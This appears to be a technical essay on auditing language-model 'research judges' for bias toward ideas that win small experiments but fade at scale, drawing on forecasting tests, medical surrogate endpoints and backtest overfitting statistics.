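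Correcting for noise does not always help a laboratory choose between judges. Provenzano gives an example with two quick measures, A and B. A's observed agreement with the slow measure is 2.0, of which 1.0 is real and the rest is due to shared error. B's is 1.2, of which 0.8 is real. Subtracting the shared error exactly cuts A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty from having few experiments unchanged, so telling A from B as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments. In a simulation based on the Zalando data, the uncorrected method ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for the most aggressive correction. The uncorrected method did better because the shared error helped show which measures were good, which may not be true of research judges. Even so, a less biased estimate of each judge's fault won't necessarily give a better ranking of the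 judges.

Averaging over more runs won't remove an effect of tuning. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a collection of web text and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original collection gave better results at one learning rate, and the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. Both rates were close to the best available, and the team averaged over three random starts. The order reversed without any change in model size, so if a large run favoured the other collection because of its learning rate, the residual would have nothing to do with scale. Before attributing a residual to scale, the auditor should check that the small-scale order survives a small change in the learning rate.

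### Pairs whose order reverses

Many judges only choose the better of two ideas. For these, the auditor can separate the discordant pairs from the concordant ones, in which the same idea wins at both sizes. Suppose a judge is right on 144 of 160 concordant pairs and 12 of 40 discordant ones. Its overall accuracy is 78%, but it is right on 90% of the concordant pairs and only 30% of the discordant ones.

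Another judge might get 128 concordant pairs and 28 discordant pairs right. Its overall accuracy is also 78%, but its accuracy on discordant pairs is 70%. A laboratory that looked only at overall accuracy would think the two judges were equally good.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* splits its test pairs in a similar way, by whether a surface feature such as mathematical complexity points to the winner. In a scale audit, the feature is having won the small experiment. Accuracy well below 50% on the discordant pairs shows that the judge is consistently choosing the small-scale winner. A smaller drop could just mean those pairs are harder, since difficulty alone would pull accuracy towards 50%.

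That reasoning depends on how the auditor counts answers. Under the same study's rule, a judge that guesses scores only 25%, so a score of 30% on discordant pairs could come from guessing. The auditor should count inconsistent answers separately.

When Foster and colleagues built their set of 1,000 pairs, they dropped those with nearly equal scores so that differences between runs would not decide the labels. A scale audit has to drop near-ties at both sizes, since a near-tie at either one can produce a reversal by chance.

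### What other judges do with the same evidence

A low score on discordant pairs still does not prove that the judge made an avoidable error. If the judge sees only the small-scale results, and nothing about them suggests which gains will fade, its best choice is always the small-scale winner. It then gets every concordant pair right and every discordant pair wrong, even though it has used its evidence as well as possible. The residual has the same weakness. When c and u have equal variances, the scores of a judge that sees only S and shrinks it correctly still have a correlation of 0.71 with u.

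The auditor can find out whether the evidence allowed better choices by giving it to other judges. Economists have long tested forecasters this way. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, compared business forecasts with simple extrapolations from past figures, which were quick and cheap to make. They thought that most forecasters probably relied on extrapolation to some degree, so the comparison could show how much their judgment added. For a research judge, the equivalent is a rule that always picks the small-scale winner. Suppose the auditor also tries the same model with an instruction to consider scale, and a panel of experts, with these results:

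| Judge | Concordant pairs right (of 160) | Discordant pairs right (of 40) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge being tested | 144 | 12 | 78% |
| Rule: pick the small-scale winner | 160 | 0 | 80% |
| Same model, told to consider scale | 146 | 22 | 84% |
| Panel of experts | 130 | 20 | 75% |
| Coin toss (on average) | 80 | 20 | 50% |

The laboratory would have chosen slightly better overall with the simple rule than with the judge. The judge disagreed with the small-scale result on 28 pairs and was right about only 12 of them.

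The model that considered scale had the same evidence as the original judge and got more pairs of both kinds right, so at least some of the judge's errors were avoidable. The panel also beat the judge on discordant pairs, but this is much weaker evidence because a coin toss would do as well as the panel on them. A judge can get more discordant pairs right just by distrusting small experiments, but it will then get more concordant pairs wrong. For example, a judge that always picked the small-scale loser would get all 40 discordant pairs right and none of the other 160.

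If none of the other judges does better, the errors may have been unavoidable, or the other judges may have been poor. Statistical predictors can be easy to beat. Wang and colleagues gave nearest neighbours and ridge regression the same records from other environments that they gave Claude Opus 5. The two methods had mean rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.25, while Opus 5 reached 0.63 without any records. A judge could therefore beat either method without using its evidence well.

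Human experts can be a weak standard too. The experts in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the majority was right less than half the time. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 69% expected if five people each tossed a coin. The experts therefore had little shared knowledge to offer on those pairs. A scale audit should give experts the small-scale results, both recipes, and enough time to study them.

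Telling a model to reason about scale may not make it a better judge either. The same study fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only examples that reached the right answer. That judge scored 48%, while one trained only on the outcomes scored 77%. The team suspects that much of the reasoning was unsound even when the answer was right, because GPT-4.1 was close to guessing before the training.

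A judge's accuracy also depends on which documents it reads. On 600 of the study's test pairs, giving GPT-4.1 summaries of whole papers raised its accuracy from 42.0% to 53.0%, but giving it only the abstracts lowered its accuracy to 38.8% and made it favour older ideas. If a judge and those it is compared with read different material, the auditor can't tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from how they reason or from what they read.

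### Errors that the judge could have predicted

If a judge forecasts the size of each gain, the auditor can look for patterns in its errors. Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted a line predicting outcomes from forecasts. If the forecasts are right on average and the errors are unrelated to them, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Any other slope means the forecaster could have reduced its errors by stretching or shrinking its forecasts. In one set of forecasts of spending on plant and equipment in the 1950s and early 1960s, the slope was about 0.6, and its departure from 1 accounted for 44% of the average squared error.

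*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also applies the test to language models, which predicted prices in an experimental market. For most agents built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old models, the errors were related to the forecasts.

Suppose a judge is asked to predict an idea's gain on a large model, L, but outputs its small-scale gain, S. Its error is L − S = −u. If c and u are independent, the slope of this error on S across ideas is −Var(u) / (Var(c) + Var(u)), which is −0.5 when their variances are equal. In that case, each extra point of predicted gain adds half a point, on average, to the amount by which the prediction exceeds the actual gain. With enough ideas, an auditor can easily detect this fault.

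But halving every forecast can easily hide this bias. Suppose c and u have zero means and variances of 1. The error becomes L − S/2 = (c − u)/2, and its covariance with S is (Var(c) − Var(u))/2 = 0. The average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. The slope disappears, but the ideas are ranked as before, because halving corrects for how much gains shrink on average without identifying which ones shrink.

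A stronger test uses more of what the judge could see. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) calls a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available when it is made. If the judge's forecasts are efficient, no visible feature of an idea should help predict the judge's error. To look for scale bias, the auditor can use features that probably mark ideas that only help at small scale. One is whether the idea is a regulariser, because regularisers help most when a model has little data for its size. Another is whether the idea builds in a strong assumption, such as that nearby words matter most, because a large model may learn the same thing from its data. Both are plausible guesses that the auditor would have to check.

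Suppose half the ideas are regularisers and lose 2 points of gain in the large model, while the rest lose nothing. Large-scale gains average 2 points in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1, so small-scale gains average 3 points overall. A judge that ignores the difference between the groups makes the best straight-line forecast of the large-scale gain, 2 + (S − 3)/2, where S is the small-scale gain. Its errors average zero and have no slope against S, so it passes the simpler test.

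Now suppose two ideas each gain 4 points at small scale. The judge predicts a gain of 2.5 for both, but in the large model the regulariser gains 2 and the other idea gains 4. Regularisers always do 2 points worse than other ideas with the same forecast. A judge that accounted for this difference would have predicted every gain exactly.

This is evidence of avoidable bias only if the judge could have known that the benefits of regularisers fade at scale. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that a test of efficiency requires only that forecasters use the information they had well, even if it was incomplete. An auditor who discovers a pattern in the test results themselves may be faulting the judge for missing something that was not known when it made its predictions. It is safer to find the pattern in ideas tested before the decision date, make sure that the judge had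 access to those results, and then check its errors on later ideas. Whoever labels the regularisers should not know how the ideas turned out.

A judge might also overrate regularisers at every size. To check, the auditor can repeat the regression with forecasts and results for small models. If regularisers fall short of the forecasts by as much in small models as in large ones, the judge overrates them generally. Only the extra shortfall in large models counts as scale bias.

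Noise in L does less harm in this regression than in the residual test. If the noise is unrelated to anything the judge saw, it makes the estimated slope less certain but does not bias it. *Forecasting* explains that an average of several forecasts can have a slope other than 1 even if every forecaster uses its own partial information efficiently, so the auditor should test each judge separately.

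### Asking about the same idea at several scales

Some checks require neither new large runs nor known outcomes. The auditor can ask the judge about the same idea in models of 150 million, 1.5 billion and 15 billion parameters, with everything else in the question unchanged or scaled by a stated rule. Each size is asked about in a separate conversation so that the judge doesn't see the comparison. If its forecast for each idea stays the same at every size, the judge is ignoring scale.

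If the forecasts do change, the auditor needs documented cases to know whether they change in the right direction. Several of the ideas whose gains researchers have measured at more than one scale would serve:

| Idea | Change in the question | What happened to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | More compute, to reach a lower loss | Grew from 7.9 times to 29 times |
| Four later improvements to the Transformer, together | More compute | Stayed roughly constant |
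| Small initialisation, with the architectural obstacles left in place | 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Shrank from 0.05 to 0.003 |
| Small initialisation, with the obstacles removed | 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Continued to help |
| Standard SOAP with large batches | 621 million to 8 billion parameters | Training became unstable and diverged |

The cases where gains grew or stayed the same matter as much as the others, because a judge that had learned only to discount small experiments might cut every forecast by 40% for the larger model. Its forecasts would move in the right direction for ideas whose gains fade but in the wrong direction for the Transformer, and it would rank the ideas the same way at both sizes. The two versions of small initialisation test whether the judge's forecasts depend on why a gain disappears.

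The auditor can also ask the judge to compare a discordant pair at both model sizes. A judge that prefers the small-scale winner for the small model and the other idea for the large one is right both times. If it prefers the small-scale winner both times, the auditor can use the comparison with other judges to check whether it had enough evidence to choose the other idea for the large model.

These questions are limited because the judge may remember the published cases, and invented variants have no known answers. The documented trends also cover only particular ranges of scale. For example, the growth in the Transformer's advantage was measured in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so it doesn't establish the right answer for models with 15 billion.

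Wang and colleagues have some of the material for a modest version of this test. Their OLMo3-100M and OLMo3-190M environments use the same software, and Opus 5 predicted gains in both. The team reports how accurate the predictions were within each environment, but not whether the predictions changed between the two sizes as the measured gains did. The models are also so close in size that many real changes would be hard to tell from noise.

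The auditor should grade the forecasts rather than the explanations, because a judge may write that a regulariser will matter less with more data and then give it the same score for the large model, or lower the score by far too much. Explanations can carry some information. Foster and colleagues found that judges chose correctly more often when their reasoning referred to earlier results or to whether the code was correct. But those may have been the easier choices, and the study did not examine reasoning about scale. Longer reasoning also does not make up for missing evidence. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Opus 5 with records reached a rank correlation of 0.89 on OLMo3-100M even at the lowest reasoning effort, well above its best result without them.

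### How medicine tests surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers face a similar problem. Finding out whether a treatment helps people live longer can take many years, so trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier result that stands in for the outcome that matters. Surrogates can mislead. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of encainide and flecainide, two heart drugs that US regulators approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but that proved harmful.

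Under the strict standard proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989), knowing which treatment a patient received should not help researchers predict the true outcome once they know the patient's results on the surrogate. The regression test with visible features applies almost the same standard to a judge, in that knowing an idea is a regulariser should not help the auditor predict its large-scale gain once the auditor knows the judge's forecast.

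Prentice's standard is hard to apply. As Buyse and colleagues point out, researchers cannot prove that a surrogate captures the whole effect of a treatment by failing to find an effect it misses. A laboratory can't show that a judge is unbiased that way either. An earlier proposal was to estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains, but in data from two ovarian cancer trials the estimate was 134%. A laboratory that estimated the share of a judge's errors due to scale could get equally odd results. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

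Buyse and colleagues instead measure two associations, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The individual-level association is how closely the surrogate and the true outcome are related among patients, after accounting for treatment. The trial-level association is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome across trials or hospitals.

| Disease | Surrogate | True outcome | Trial-level association | Individual-level association |
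|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time until the cancer progressed | Survival time | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease | Change in sight after six months | Change in sight after one year | 0.69 | 0.48 |

They accepted the surrogate for ovarian cancer and rejected the one for eye disease.

The trial-level association corresponds to comparing S with L across ideas. It equals 1 if the effects on the true outcome are always the same multiple of the effects on the surrogate, so if every gain halves with scale, the small experiment counts as a perfect surrogate. The ovarian cancer data come close to this, with the treatment's effect on survival about 0.6 of its effect on the time to progression, on a logarithmic scale. The effect on progression predicted the effect on survival very well, but subtracting one from the other would have suggested a large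 loss.

The individual-level association has no exact counterpart when model size changes, because a patient has both a time to progression and a survival time, but a single model can't be both small and large. The nearest equivalent is a pilot experiment that stops a run early, since a run that continues to the end provides both an early loss and a final one. Even a close association between those two losses could mislead. Good recipes may tend to have lower losses throughout training, but lowering the learning rate too soon can improve the early loss and worsen the final one. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes a similar danger in medicine. Factors that affect both the surrogate and the final outcome can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and patients with better surrogate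 results do better, yet the treatment does harm.

Time can also distort the association. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) reports simulations in which a standard measure of individual-level association was consistently too high when the surrogate was whether a patient responded to treatment and the true outcome was survival time. One explanation is that patients who live longer have more time to respond. Records of research ideas could be distorted in the same way, since an idea that developers keep working on has more chances to succeed at every scale.

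Buyse and colleagues divided the ovarian cancer data into 50 groups of patients, mostly by hospital, and every group compared the same two drug combinations. The most serious difference is that in a scale audit every idea is a different treatment, and the laboratory will later use the judge on kinds of ideas that nobody has tried in a large model. Evidence that small-scale gains from optimisers carry over, or that a judge recognises those that don't, may therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle a new architecture.

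## How few cases there are and what repeated use does to them

All these tests need ideas whose gains someone has measured in both small and large models, and few such results are public. The main public studies compare ten optimisers, about a dozen changes to the Transformer and 25 collections of training text at more than one model size.

| Largest model in the comparison | Ideas with public results | Which ideas |
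|---|---|---|
| About 1 to 3 billion parameters | About 50 | Optimisers, changes to the Transformer, collections of text |
| 7 billion parameters or more | About 5 | A linear-attention hybrid, Muon, SOAP, Hyperball, sliding-window attention |
| A frontier run of 10²⁶ operations | None known | |

A wider search would add cases to the first two rows. But an auditor could not rank the five ideas in the second row against one another, because they come from different recipes. Some of the comparisons that tested these ideas changed the batch size or other settings along with the idea.

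Even the first row has fewer cases than it appears to. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned all ten rivals to AdamW in smaller models but took only the most promising to 1.2 billion parameters, so the weakest have no result at the largest size. They also list ten published optimisers whose inventors claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times, but they tested only some of these.

Ordinary comparisons are far easier to collect than large-scale outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses published benchmark results to build a dataset large enough to fine-tune 8-billion-parameter models. Nobody could build a comparable set of large-scale outcomes from public sources.

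*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recommends tuning and measuring ideas thoroughly in small models and then scaling up the winner, and it describes the final scale-up as the easy part. If that is right, a laboratory can build good models with few large runs. But following this advice gives only one large-scale result per study, always for the small-scale winner, and a discordant pair needs a large-scale result for the loser too. Extrapolating from the small runs can't reliably supply that result, because small errors compound.

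### How many ideas reach large models

No laboratory seems to have published how many ideas it tests at large scale and how many survive. The nearest thing is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted in Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*. He said that every frontier company regularly discovers many compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and once in a while of about 10. The remark gives the size of the successes but not the number of failures or the scale at which the gains were measured.

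The NanoGPT speedrun, an open project, adds a little more evidence. Its contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the project in April 2026. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, 4o4-ai's summary of that review, reports that 36 contributors had set 77 records in under two years and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. The summary names one contribution that reached frontier-scale models, Muon, which appeared in the third record.

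One in 77 is a lower limit, since laboratories may use other ideas from the speedrun without announcing it. The rate is also odd because some records came from upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting, and the list leaves out attempts that failed to set a record.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a count from another AI system, DeepScientist, which generated about 5,000 ideas, 21 of which led to real advances, or roughly 1 in 240. That figure measures how often ideas work at all, but an auditor would need to know how many of the 21 still worked in a much larger model.

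### What twenty or forty pairs can show

Suppose a judge is right on 6 of 20 discordant pairs. A fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the judge prefers small-scale winners. If the judge is right on 12 of 40, its accuracy is the same but the probability falls to about 2%. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is still wide, from about 17% to 47%.

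A test of this size can easily miss serious bias. If a judge's true accuracy on discordant pairs is 30%, the test has about a 42% chance of producing a significant result (at the usual 5% level) with 20 pairs and about a 70% chance with 40. Milder bias is much harder to detect. If the true accuracy is 40%, the auditor would need about 200 discordant pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result.

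If one pair in five is discordant, as in the DataDecide study of training text, an auditor needs 200 pairs to get 40 discordant ones, and 1,000 pairs to get 200. Some pairs will also be unusable. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some benchmarks only models trained with a lot of compute score above chance. Small models' scores on those benchmarks don't order a pair meaningfully, so the auditor can't classify it as discordant or concordant.

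### Why 190 pairs are not 190 observations

Twenty ideas form 190 pairs, but these give less evidence than 190 independent pairs would. Each idea appears in 19 of them, so one unusual idea can decide much of the result. Suppose the two best ideas in small models are the two worst in large ones, while the other eighteen keep their order. Each of the two then forms a discordant pair with all eighteen others, making 36 discordant pairs, or 19% of the total. A judge that overrates both ideas gets all 36 wrong. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce so extreme a result less than once in ten billion tests, but the auditor has seen only two mistakes, one about each idea.

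A judge that ranks n ideas at random gives a rough measure of the loss. Its pairwise accuracy varies as much as it would with 9n(n − 1) / (2(2n + 5)) independent pairs. For twenty ideas, that is 38 pairs, about 8 of them discordant.

The auditor can allow for this by resampling ideas instead of pairs. The auditor draws twenty ideas at random from the twenty, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then recalculates the judge's accuracy on the pairs those ideas form, leaving out any pair of an idea with itself, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. The test in the example depends on just two ideas, the ones that fell, and about 12% of the draws would include neither and so contain no discordant pairs.

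Ideas also come in families, so a judge that overrates one matrix-based optimiser will probably overrate the next. Of the ten rivals to AdamW that Wen, Hall and colleagues tested, four are matrix-based (Muon, Scion, Kron and SOAP). Despite their different update rules, all four gave a speedup of about 1.3 times in models under 520 million parameters. An auditor who treated them as four separate examples of a gain that shrinks with scale would be counting much the same evidence four times.

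The remedy is to resample whole families. Wang and colleagues sorted their 71 test changes into 69 families by meaning and resampled those families 3,000 times, using the same draws for every predictor so that differences between predictors would be comparable. They also removed near-duplicates of the test changes from the records the judge saw. For OLMo3-100M, giving the judge these records improved the rank correlation by 0.14, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.28. That interval is wide even with 69 families, and a scale audit might have only five or ten.

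With so few families, resampling is unreliable. It can show how much the result depends on the families in the set, but it can't represent kinds of ideas that nobody has tested at large scale.

### The best of twenty judges

A laboratory usually tests several judges, with different base models, prompts and training data, and keeps the one that scores best. Suppose it compares 20 judges on 40 discordant pairs, and every judge is guessing. Each score has a standard deviation of about 7.9 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of 50%. The winner will therefore score about 65% and appear to have learned to discount gains that fade at larger scale.

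Picking the best of many scores also makes biased judges look better. If all 20 judges have a true accuracy of 30%, the best will score about 43% on 40 pairs, which is hard to tell from chance. A laboratory could therefore clear a biased judge by testing enough versions of it.

The formula behind the 1.9 comes from finance, where analysts test trading strategies on past prices before investing. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, examined how often these backtests make worthless strategies look good. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. For N independent strategies with no skill, the expected best score in standard deviations is approximately

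(1 − γ)·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)),

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve.

With one year of data, the best of ten worthless strategies has an average Sharpe ratio of 1.57. With five years, an analyst who tries more than about 45 can expect a best ratio of at least 1 by luck. Even a simple strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions, enough for an expected best ratio above 2.6 on one year of data. Similarly, if a judge's prompt has seven such settings and every version guesses at random, the best of the 128 can be expected to score about 71% on 40 discordant pairs.

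Bailey and colleagues rearranged the formula to find how much data an analyst needs for a given number of attempts. For 20 judges, the same calculation gives about 360 discordant pairs, or 1,800 pairs in all, to keep the luckiest judge's expected score below 55%. This assumes the judges' scores are independent. Versions of the same judge usually share many mistakes, so 20 of them may amount to only a few independent attempts, and the inflation in the top score will be smaller.

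The researchers' main demand is that anyone who reports a backtest also report how many strategies they tried. This count is needed even when the analyst reserves some data for testing, because if they try enough strategies, one can pass on the reserved data by luck. An audit report should likewise state how many judges the laboratory scored on the audit set, including those it abandoned.

*What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applies this rule to trading strategies that language models propose. Its software records every attempt and uses them all to calculate the "probability of backtest overfitting", another measure from Bailey and co-workers. The procedure divides the price history into 16 blocks. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks, it finds the strategy that did best on those eight and checks how it ranks on the other eight. The probability is the share of splits in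 which that strategy ranks at or below the median on the other eight.

An auditor could apply the same method to judges by splitting the ideas into blocks by family. A high probability of overfitting would mean that choosing the top judge on the audit set is little better than picking one at random. However, the method excludes every pair with one idea in each half, which leaves very few discordant pairs in a small audit set. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) also notes that the method works only for a choice among several candidates, so it can't assess a single judge.

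### Rationing the answers

The calculation for the best of 20 judges assumes that the laboratory chose all 20 in advance. More often, the laboratory tests one judge, changes the prompt in response to the score, and repeats the process.

Reusing a holdout set can greatly inflate measured accuracy even when there is plenty of data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features each, labelled them by coin toss, and split them evenly into training and holdout sets. Because the labels were random, no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They kept only features that were related to the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%. If the classifier had been chosen without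 looking at the holdout set, its measured accuracy would have been off by around half a percentage point.

Developers do much the same thing, with 40 pairs instead of 10,000 examples, when they notice which audit pairs each prompt gets right and merge the best parts of several prompts.

Dwork and colleagues propose two ways to limit how much each answer reveals about the holdout set. In one, Thresholdout, a program compares a model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the holdout score is similar. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. After doing this a set number of times, it stops answering. Thresholdout prevented the false result in the coin-toss experiment.

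An audit set is far too small for the formal guarantee. To answer 20 queries to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, allowing for one case of overfitting, the theorem requires over two million independent holdout examples. The proof is very conservative, and the researchers used looser settings in their own experiment, but they still used 10,000 holdout examples. With 40 pairs, noise strong enough to hide individual cases would also hide most real differences between judges.

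Their other method, SparseValidate, suits a small set better. It answers only yes or no, and it limits both the number of questions and the number of times it gives the informative answer. This helps because the error bound grows with the number of possible sequences of answers. Suppose a laboratory may submit up to 20 judges, learns only whether each passes, and must stop at the first pass. The answers can then form at most 21 sequences, because the first pass can come at any of the 20 submissions or not at all. If the auditor instead reported exact scores on 40 pairs, each answer alone could take 41 values. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes a method by Blum and Hardt for keeping competition leaderboards accurate. The analysis of that method also depends on how briefly the answers can be written down.

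The pass mark still has to rise with the number of attempts. If the pass mark is 26 out of 40, a judge that guesses has about a 4% chance of passing in a single attempt. Keeping its total chance under 5% across 20 attempts requires a pass mark of 30. A good judge, with a true accuracy of 70%, would score at least 26 about 81% of the time but at least 30 only about 31% of the time. Frequent testing therefore makes the audit worse at recognising good judges, even when the auditor reveals almost nothing.

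For this reason, a laboratory should use one set of ideas for everyday comparisons and reserve another for a single test of the judge it chooses. It should keep each family of ideas within one set, because if Muon were in one and SOAP in the other, what the laboratory learned from the first would influence the result on the second. The drawback is that each set is smaller than the full collection.

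Fresh results are the only complete remedy. Bailey and colleagues praise a version of this in finance, which they call model sequestration. Two researchers presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of prices, which did not yet exist. A judge that rates ideas before a reserved run faces the same test. But twenty new ideas require a set of large runs and add the equivalent of only about 8 independent discordant pairs, so replacing used cases will be slow.

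### Training on a result or testing with it

Each new large-scale result could also help to train the judge, whereas using it as a test would not improve the judge. A judge can't learn from small experiments which gains fade at larger scale, so the few large results may be its only direct evidence and might be far more valuable than so few examples would usually be. Guo and colleagues found that their misled model recovered quickly once its training data included some inexpensive experiments that supported the right conclusion.

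Without testing, the laboratory can't tell whether the training worked, since the judge may have memorized the outcomes it was trained on. An undetected bias would affect every idea the judge ranks from then on.

With so few examples, the judge may well learn details of the cases instead of the general rule. Suppose it is given ten ideas, some of whose gains faded at larger scale, and the ideas differ in a thousand irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as whether the description mentions memory. On average, about one of those features will match all ten outcomes by chance. The judge could also learn a rule that is too narrow, such as "discount the Muon optimiser", which would not help it judge a regulariser.

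A laboratory can use the same results for both auditing and training if it audits first. It records the judge's score, does the run, counts the result in the audit, and only then adds it to the training records. It tests the next version of the judge on new ideas. This is usually the better choice because it wastes no results and delays training by a few months at most. However, the audit applies only to the old version. Training on the new results could remove the bias, leave it unchanged, or replace it with excessive distrust of small experiments, and the laboratory won't know which until more runs finish.

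Cross-validation gives an earlier indication. The laboratory hides one family of ideas, trains the judge on the others, tests it on the hidden family and repeats this for each family. Wang and colleagues used a grouped version to set up their two statistical predictors, keeping similar changes on the same side of each split. Cross-validation is particularly easy with a judge that reads its records in the prompt, as theirs does, because the laboratory can hide a family by deleting some text. A fine-tuned judge needs retraining each time. With either kind of judge, the people who design the prompt or the training method have seen all the outcomes, including those of the hidden family, and this can influence their design choices.

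### Pooling private results

Laboratories could get more cases by combining their records. If five laboratories each contributed twenty ideas and each compared only its own, the earlier formula would give the equivalent of about 190 independent pairs, about 38 of them discordant. Ranking all 100 ideas together would raise the equivalent number of pairs only to about 217, so the laboratories would lose little by keeping their own baselines and measures.

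They have strong reasons to refuse. Competitors would learn which ideas to adopt from a list of those that survived scaling, and even a list of failures would spare them the expense of repeating the same experiments. Wang and colleagues warn that better prediction could concentrate advantages among organisations with large archives of experiments. That potential advantage is another reason for those organisations to keep their archives private.

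Laboratories seldom release information about single ideas. In December 2026, after OpenAI had shared some internal training data, Kaplan published the pretraining loss curves of successive Claude models. IT之家 reports a comparison in which GPT-4.5's loss is 0.876 and GPT-4o's is about 0.904. An auditor can't tell from such figures which changes to the training recipe lowered the loss, or what each would have done in a small model.

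An outside reviewer could see the private results without publishing them. METR did something similar from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when it examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, to estimate how fast the company was improving them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The same objections would apply to a list of research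 ideas.

An audit could publish much less than METR wanted to. A reviewer could run the same judge on each laboratory's private cases and release only the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs and how many of each the judge got right. The judge would have to read the ideas without exposing them to its owner, for instance by running on computers the reviewer controls. The reviewer would also need to choose the cases, or at least see the full list of large runs, since a laboratory that picked its own could leave out the ideas it most wanted to hide. The counts would mislead if all five laboratories had tried Muon, so the reviewer would have to match ideas across laboratories and resample matching ideas as one family.
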